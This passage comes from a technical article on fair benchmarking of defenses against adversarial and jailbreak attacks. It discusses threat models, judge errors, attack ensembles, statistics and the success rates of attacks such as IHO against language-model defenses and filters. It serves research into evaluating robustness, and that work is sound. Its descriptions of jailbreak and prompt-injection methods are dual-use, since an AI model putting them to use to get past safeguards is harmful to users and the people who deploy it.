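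Technical failures can also cause judging errors. HarmBench's scoring software counts a reply as safe if the call to the judge fails, for instance because of an outage or a used-up quota. If calls start failing halfway through the replies for one defense and continue to fail, a true attack success rate of 60% per attempt appears as 30%, with no error message, and that defense moves up the ranking.

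Zhang and colleagues confirmed that each of the 31 combinations had all 10,000 verdicts, that the software had read every verdict normally and that the run had finished successfully. In the later temperature experiment, two undefended runs lost 102 and 44 verdicts. The researchers calculated that if every missing verdict had been a success, one count would have risen from 83 to at most 84 and the other would have stayed at 86, so the losses couldn't affect the comparison.

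### How far the tests agree with one another

If every test ranked the defenses in the same order, the choice of average would hardly matter. Kendall's W measures how close a set of rankings comes to that. Suppose $k$ tests each rank $n$ defenses, and let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that defense $i$ receives. Then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{k^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the rank sums. W is 1 if all the tests give the same order. It is 0 if the rankings cancel out so completely that every defense has the same rank sum. The average rank correlation between two of the tests is $(kW-1)/(k-1)$. For the seven defenses and five attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, W is 0.65, which reflects broad agreement about the best and worst defenses and disagreement about those in the middle.

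Agreement was much weaker in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It tested three language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers, also language models, could read the defender's earlier responses and change their approach over 15 rounds. In the first round, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded, too few to rank the models. Over all 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded. The models' rankings differed considerably between scenarios, with a W of 0.21, equivalent to an average correlation between scenarios of about 0.17.

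Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, and Jain and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The published number of transcripts implies 15 attacks on each model per scenario, so that scenario accounts for 9 of the 26 successes against Claude Opus 4.6. Without it, the overall rates would be 5.7% and 11.3%, making GPT-5.4 look about twice as vulnerable. A company whose product resembled that scenario would have good reason to choose GPT-5.4, while most others would have some reason to choose Claude Opus 4.6.

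Part of the disagreement is probably noise. With 15 attacks per model in each scenario and most rates near 10%, one or two lucky successes can change the order. Six of the 21 scenarios didn't distinguish any pair of models. But random rankings of three models would produce a W as high as 0.21 only about 1% of the time, so the scenarios share some information about which models are stronger.

The larger benchmark by Xu and colleagues shows more agreement. Across its 13 attacks, W is 0.57 for the five defenses on Mistral-7B and 0.48 for the same defenses on Llama-3-8B. Hidden State Guard has the best average rank on both models, although it comes last on both under an attack that translates requests into other languages. Average ranks also depend on the protected model. Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, has the worst average rank on Mistral and the second best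 on Llama.

Xu and colleagues also ran the 13 attacks against ten language models without added defenses, released between 2023 and 2025. W is 0.53 for these models, mainly because their average attack success rates range widely, from 17% to 62%, and almost any attack ranks a very weak model below a strong one. For the three models with the lowest averages, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, W drops to 0.09, about what random rankings would give. Picking models with similar averages lowers W, so 0.09 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. But a buyer is more likely to be choosing among the strongest models than between a strong one and a weak one, and the 13 attacks' rankings of the strongest three barely agree.

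## How to compare defenses without being misled

A tester can prevent most false rankings by following these steps in order: set the threat model, choose attacks suited to each family of defense, run every attack on every defense, tune an additional attack for each defense, combine the results case by case, and publish the full table of results. Every step takes work, and tuning the attacks usually takes the most.

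### Fix the threat model

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines an attacker by goal, control, knowledge and access. The attacker wants Google's Gemini, working as an assistant, to send private data to an outsider. They control some of the data Gemini retrieves, such as an incoming email, but not the user's request. They may know what the user tends to ask, but not the private details they want to steal. While preparing the attack, they see either Gemini's output alone or some of its probabilities as well.

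A tester who writes this down before the first run can't later pick the budget or level of access at which a favored defense wins. But the result is also narrower. A ranking for attackers who see only replies doesn't apply to attackers who have the weights, and a ranking of models doesn't apply directly to products. Shi and colleagues test the Gemini model by itself and point out that Google's products add safeguards that change how often attacks succeed.

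### Match the attacks to the defenses

A benchmark that leaves out the attacks a family handles badly will overrate that family. A minimum set for some common families would be:

| If the comparison includes | the tests need at least |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifiers | Attacks under every norm that the threat model allows |
| Defenses that distort scores or gradients | Several search rules, including one that uses no gradient |
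| Defenses that add randomness | Attacks that average several replies |
| Screening filters | Attacks that change the wording between attempts |
| Self-check defenses | Attacks that change the form of the request |
| Models trained on known attacks | Attacks unlike those in the training data |

This step takes expertise, because someone has to understand how each defense works.

The tester then runs every attack on every defense, including pairs that look pointless. Zhang and colleagues expected rewording to get more requests past both of their filters than surface changes would, but this held for only one filter. A tester who skips pairs based on such a guess may miss the one that changes the ranking.

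Testing every attack against every defense takes a lot of computation. With 512 attempts at each of 100 requests, each pairing takes 51,200 replies, so a grid of eight attacks and five defenses takes about two million, and a judge has to score them all. AutoAttack saves work by running each attack only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. That gives the combined result but not the separate success rate of each attack, so nobody can check afterward how much the ranking depends on any one of them.

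### Give each defense an equally determined attacker

Testing every defense with the same attacks leaves a gap of unknown size between each defense's measured and true robustness. Attacks tailored to each defense can shrink that gap, but if testers spend a month attacking one defense and an afternoon attacking another, the ranking partly reflects the difference in effort.

Effort includes queries, computing time, and people's working hours and knowledge. Knowledge alone can change a ranking. MELON fell behind a rival filter once the attacker had a description of how MELON worked. The tester should therefore give every attacker the same kind of information about their target defense.

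Equal effort can still overestimate the robustness of some defenses more than others, because some take longer to understand. Suppose that after ten hours of work, the attack success rate has leveled off at 40% against defense A, while the rate against defense B has reached 35% and is still climbing. Stopping there would rank B first, even though its rate may later exceed A's. It is better to record the success rate throughout and continue until both curves flatten, so the time needed can't be fixed in advance.

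Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also ask developers to release the code and an easy way to interact with the defense, so that other people can try. Outside testers are important because developers have a reason to stop early. Testers should also run each tailored attack, no matter who wrote it, on every other defense it applies to and add the results to the grid as another row.

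### Keep the worst result for each case, and publish the grid

An attacker who fails with one attack can try another, so a case should count as broken if any attack breaks it. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the flaws of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of image defenses.

An extra attack can raise but never lower the number of cases broken by at least one attack, so this count is a fair comparison only if each defense faced a comparable list of attacks. The count also includes cases that the judge wrongly marked as broken under any of those attacks. To compute it, the tester has to store the result of each attack on each case, which takes little space but some discipline.

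Publishing the whole grid lets a buyer delete the rows outside their own threat model and compare defenses on the rest. Attack texts can help real attackers, but a tester can publish which cases each attack broke without including the texts. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, plan to release their code and trained attackers but not a collection of attack texts and replies, because anyone could use those without skill.

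### Choosing an ensemble of attacks within a budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* describes how to choose a smaller set of attacks on image classifiers that needs less computation, and how to measure what that set misses. It starts with seven attack methods. All seven can also target different wrong labels, and five can start from different random points. It measures computation in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the classifier. Each run is limited to 1,000 queries per image, and the whole ensemble to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000.

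The attack frontier is the result of running the entire pool and keeping, for each image, the smallest change that any attack found. The Attack Optimality Index measures how close one attack, or an ensemble, comes to that frontier. Let $A_a$ be the area under the robustness curve that attack $a$ measures for a classifier, and let $A_*$ be the area under the frontier's curve. Let $R$ be the area if no attack ever succeeded, which is the classifier's ordinary accuracy times the size at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Then

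$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{R-A_a}{R-A_*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the whole pool at every size scores 1. For example, the index is 0.9 when $R$ is 1.8, the frontier's area is 0.8, and the attack's area is 0.9.

Trying every possible division of the queries would take too long, so a greedy algorithm builds the ensemble step by step. Starting from nothing, it considers every way to give one attack more queries and picks the one with the largest gain per added query:

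$$\text{gain}=\frac{\overline{\text{AOI}}_{\text{after}}-\overline{\text{AOI}}_{\text{before}}}{\text{queries added}}.$$

The bar means an average over 17 training classifiers. The algorithm chooses 100 extra queries that raise this average by 0.4 points over 500 that raise it by 1 point, because the gain per query is larger. A strong attack that breaks the same images the ensemble already breaks adds almost nothing, so the algorithm picks a weaker attack that breaks different ones. It stops when the budget runs out or nothing improves the average. The resulting ensemble may not be the best possible one.

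The researchers then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 classifiers that had played no part in the selection.

| Norm | Average AOI, AutoAttack | Average AOI, ensemble | Ensemble at least as good on AOI | Ensemble at least as good at the standard size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

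*Ensembles with 12,000 queries, in percent, from* Adversarial Frontiers. *AutoAttack's averages follow from its published scores.*

The comparison is not quite even, because AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 queries per image on these classifiers, and the researchers computed its index from a curve they filled in from ten sizes. But the ensemble's advantage under $\ell_2$ doesn't depend on extra queries, since its 4,000-query version was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard size on all 13 classifiers.

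A fair ranking needs an attack that overestimates every defense's robustness by a similar amount, and the ensemble comes closer to that too. Under $\ell_2$, AutoAttack's index ranges from 93.7 to 99.99 across the 13 classifiers, while the ensemble's ranges from 98.4 to 99.95. AutoAttack did worst on I3, an ImageNet model. It measured 20.3% robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size, and the ensemble lowered that to 15.5%. A leaderboard based on AutoAttack would therefore overstate I3's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points and that of some competitors by almost nothing.

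Because the three ensembles are nested, more queries can lower a classifier's measured curve but not raise it. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, a tester can stop, because more queries on the new classifier could not close the gap. This assumes that the 12,000 queries found the established classifier's weaknesses.

That assumption also limits the method, because the frontier is only as strong as the pool. An index of 1 means the ensemble did as well as all the pool's attacks together. If all those attacks fail against a defense for the same reason, such as hidden gradients, the ensemble scores 1 and the defense looks robust. Even on ordinary adversarially trained models, AutoAttack beat the ensemble under $\ell_\infty$ on 8 of the 13 classifiers, by up to 0.9 points. A tester can run both and, for each image, keep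 the result that is worse for the defense.

Building the frontier also costs more than the query budget suggests, since someone first has to run every attack on all the training classifiers.

### Can a standard attack replace tailored ones?

Tailoring an attack to each defense is slow, so many researchers want one standard attack that anyone can run on any defense. The experience of an earlier project, RobustML, supports their case. It collected developers' claims and outsiders' attacks but ran no attacks itself. Croce and colleagues report that submissions didn't come often enough to give a full picture of the field.

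RobustBench combines the two approaches. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every entry themselves, and a permanent entry needs a public paper and access to the trained model. They also invite tailored attacks and list, in a separate column, the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries, that figure is at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. The gap is this small partly because the leaderboard excludes designs on which AutoAttack is unreliable. Croce and colleagues say they chose a reliable evaluation over one open to every defense, and would lift the restrictions if a standard test for the excluded designs appeared.

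Limbach and colleagues argue that language models need an equivalent of AutoAttack and propose Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). The attack needs only the tested system's replies, so it works on a whole product, including its filters. Against Circuit Breakers, IHO succeeded on 72% of 40 requests it had not trained on, with 512 attempts at each, while the best of seven comparison attacks succeeded on 25%. With a screening filter added, the figures were 57% and 20%. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter, IHO succeeded on 85% of requests with 128 attempts at each, compared with 27.5% for the better of two other attacks.

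Nasr and colleagues argue against standard tests. They say that limiting the attacker's computing power hides how strong a defense is, that people still find attacks that automated searches miss, and that developers should not treat any automated attack as a target to defend against. Limbach and colleagues reply that Nasr and colleagues' attacks need manual changes for each defense, enormous computing power and proprietary models, and that the code isn't public. Few academic groups could repeat such a test on every new defense.

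The two sides are closer than they sound, since IHO uses the same procedure each time but trains a new attacker for each system rather than reusing a fixed set of texts. Reusing one attacker everywhere would take less training, but Limbach and colleagues found that this works badly when the system the attacker was trained on and the system it is used against differ greatly in robustness. An attacker trained on a weakly defended model did poorly against strong defenses, and one trained on a strong defense did worse against weak ones. A benchmark that reused one attacker would therefore overrate the defenses that least resembled the one the attacker was trained on.

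The larger danger is that developers will fit their defenses to the standard. Once they know which attack decides the ranking, they can train against it or adjust the defense until the attack fails. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

It might help for attack benchmarks to keep their requests private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a similar approach, a US government program that evaluates AI models on data they could not have seen. But a developer who has the standard attack can practice against it on other requests, so the benchmark would need to keep some kinds of attack private too.

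A standard attack is good at exposing weak defenses but poor at identifying the strongest, because a defense that withstands it may still fail against another attack. Testers can therefore run the standard attack on every defense, then tailor attacks first to the defenses that did best. If the standard attack succeeds 60% of the time against defense B, and a tailored attack succeeds only 30% of the time against defense A, more work on B can't put it ahead. Only a better attack on A could change the ranking, so the remaining effort should go there. When the two results are close, both defenses need tailored attacks.

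### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose attacks break 12 of 100 cases under defense A and 10 of 100 under B. If the tester used different cases for each defense, the 95% margin of error on the 2-point difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{100}}\approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 points. The true difference could be anything from about 11 points in B's favor to 7 in A's. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so bringing it down to 2 points takes about 1,900 cases per defense. Even then, a test of two defenses that really differ by 2 points would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,800 cases.

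Repeated attempts at the same request don't count as extra cases. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each of 100 requests has 10,000 replies but only 100 cases. JailbreakBench, the public collection that Limbach and colleagues used, has 100 requests.

Using the same cases for both defenses usually helps a great deal. If $b$ cases broke only under A and $c$ only under B, the margin for $n$ cases is

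$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

| Broken under both | Only under A | Only under B | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 9.2 |

*Three ways to get 12 and 10 broken cases out of 100.*

All three margins exceed the 2-point difference, so none of these results can rank the defenses. If the overlap matches the middle row, about 760 shared cases would reduce the margin to 2 points, rather than 1,900 separate cases for each defense. When $b$ and $c$ are this small, the formula is only rough, and an exact test that treats each one-sided case as a coin toss is safer.

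A table with many defenses needs a stricter standard. Seven defenses make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false difference on average.

### Seeds for training and for attacks

Cases are only one source of chance. A defense can come out differently each time someone trains it, and a search can have good or bad luck. To separate the two, a tester trains $t$ copies of the defense and runs the attack with $s$ seeds on every copy, which statisticians call a crossed design. The standard error of the average result, leaving aside the choice of cases, is then

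$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{t}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_{TA}^2}{ts}},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the spread between trained copies, $\sigma_A$ the spread between attack seeds and $\sigma_{TA}$ the spread from particular combinations of the two.

Suppose that $\sigma_T$ is 10 points, $\sigma_A$ is 4 and the combinations add no further variation. Running twenty attack seeds on one copy gives a standard error of 10 points. Running the same five seeds on each of four copies also takes 20 runs but reduces the standard error to 5.3 points. A tester with only one copy is also likely to underestimate the error, because they can see only the spread between attack seeds and would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points. Using four copies requires three more training runs. A buyer who will install one particular released model can skip these, since the other copies don't matter to them.

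A statistical model can handle all these sources of chance together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each test item along with the ability of each system. NIST, which published the work, says that the method can also split the variation in results into its sources. The demonstration used 22 language models on three ordinary benchmarks, without attacks, but the same form suits a results grid. If $p$ is the chance that attack $a$ breaks case $i$ under defense $d$, then

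$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+\delta_d+\alpha_a+\gamma_{ad}+u_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $\delta_d$ and $\alpha_a$ belong to the defense and the attack, and $u_i$ is how easily the case breaks. The term $\gamma_{ad}$ is the interaction on this scale. Analysts who leave it out to get a simpler model assume that changing the attack can never reverse the order of two defenses.

### Leaving out one attack at a time

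A tester can see how much a ranking depends on the choice of attacks by removing each attack in turn and ranking the defenses again. This requires no new experiments if every defense has already been tested against every attack.

Limbach and colleagues' results show why it is worth doing. They tested Circuit Breakers and two forms of adversarial training, LAT and CAT, on Llama-3-8B.

| Defense | 40 requests, without IHO | 40 requests, with IHO | 60 requests, without IHO | 60 requests, with IHO |
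|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 25 | 72 | 32 | 62 |
| LAT | 38 | 45 | 22 | 55 |
| CAT | 45 | 53 | 42 | 57 |

*Highest success rate of any attack, in percent, from the results of Limbach and colleagues. IHO trained on the 60 requests but not on the 40.*

Adding the IHO attack moves Circuit Breakers from first to third among the three defenses on the 40 requests, and from second to third on the 60. Anyone who published the ranking before IHO existed would have had no warning of this change.

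The new ranking is also uncertain. With 40 requests, an unpaired difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, roughly the size of the gaps between Circuit Breakers and CAT in both columns. Of the 60 requests, IHO broke only about three more under Circuit Breakers than under CAT. Judging errors may also have inflated the figure for Circuit Breakers.

### Checks on the attack and the judge

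A low success rate may mean that the attack is broken. One of several easy checks is to increase the attack's budget by allowing more steps or larger changes, which should raise the success rate. If the rate falls instead, the attack is probably getting stuck, and its result at the smaller budget is suspect too.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. An attacker who may change every pixel freely can replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so if the classifier still seems to withstand some attempts, the attack is at fault. Language models have no exact equivalent of this test, but a tester can run the attack on the undefended model, using cases that other attacks have already broken. None of the adaptive attacks of He and colleagues broke more than 57.5% of such cases, so they would have done badly on this check.

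Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, because they have more information. So RobustBench prints a warning if AutoAttack's gradient-free search lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond its gradient attacks. At the time of the paper, one model had triggered the warning. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack. It fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran the gradient-free search from 30 starting points instead of one.

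Repeated attempts at a request have to differ. To check this, Zhang and colleagues divide the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In their main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1. They advise treating a low value as a warning rather than proof of an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

The judge needs checking on each defense separately. Limbach and colleagues had one researcher label a sample of the replies that their automated judge had scored as harmful, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. They then corrected the success rates. If a share $\hat p$ of the judge's positive verdicts is right, and the judge gave $K$ positive verdicts for a request, the chance that at least one of them is right is

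$$1-(1-\hat p)^K.$$

If $\hat p$ is one half, a request with one positive verdict counts as 0.5 of a success, and a request with five counts as 0.97. The formula optimistically assumes that the errors are independent, but a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will probably misclassify similar ones.

By this method, automated judges overestimated success rates by up to 213%, or about three times the corrected rate. The correction lowered the rate especially far for Circuit Breakers, compared with the other systems the researcher labeled. LAT and CAT were not labeled, so nobody knows whether the same correction would put Circuit Breakers back ahead. Labeling a few hundred replies per defense takes several days of unpleasant work, but without it, a difference between defenses may only reflect how often the judge is wrong about each one.

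Finally, a tester should report how well each defended system does its ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices, which fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

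The draft is mostly about measuring what models can do. In a comment on it, Princeton University quotes the draft's statement that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness, and urges NIST to widen the scope in the final version.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best practices in July that explicitly exclude the subject. The document doesn't cover red-team testing, in which people or programs probe a system for weaknesses, even where testers can automate it. It also doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results.

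A tester can follow both documents and still publish a ranking based on running one weak attack against every defense. The documents support good habits, such as stating the objective first and reporting uncertainty, but neither requires testers to use adaptive attacks, tune them equally, or compare each defense's worst result.

### When to claim an order

A tester should claim that A is more robust than B only if four conditions hold:

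1. Both defenses faced the same attacks under one threat model, as well as tailored attacks of equal effort.
2. The paired interval for the difference in broken cases excludes zero. If the claim is about a training method, the interval includes the variation between trained copies.
3. A stays ahead when the tester leaves out any single attack.
4. The attacks and the judge pass their checks on both defenses.

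If any condition fails, the tester should report the two as unordered.

Two CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers* come close to meeting the rule. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of the standard size, C6 has 66.7% robust accuracy and C9 has 36.0%, with a margin of about 4 points. C6 also leads at every other size, and AutoAttack finds nearly the same gap at the standard size. The claim that C6 is more robust applies only to these two trained models under $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_1$, C9 leads by 40.3% to 7.8%.

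SAGE and the LlamaGuard-3 filter don't meet this standard, even on Llama-3.1-8B, the model where they seemed furthest apart. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the filter's worst result on that model was 17 behaviors better than SAGE's. Without the strongest attack, and with SAGE's counts taken from the corrected fixed-form attack, the lead shrinks to between 7 and 9 behaviors, which is smaller than the unpaired margin of about 14.

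When two defenses are unordered, one may still be better than the other. In the tests by Fu and colleagues on RegNet-Y, DLD's lead over AAA-linear depends entirely on the reversing tactic, so the pair stays unordered until someone has worked as hard on an attack against DLD. A buyer can still reject AAA-linear, because a known attack cuts its accuracy to 17.5%, regardless of how DLD performs.

A published table should put defenses that have no clear order in one group without rank numbers, next to the full grid of results. A buyer can then choose among them by cost, speed or how many harmless requests they refuse.
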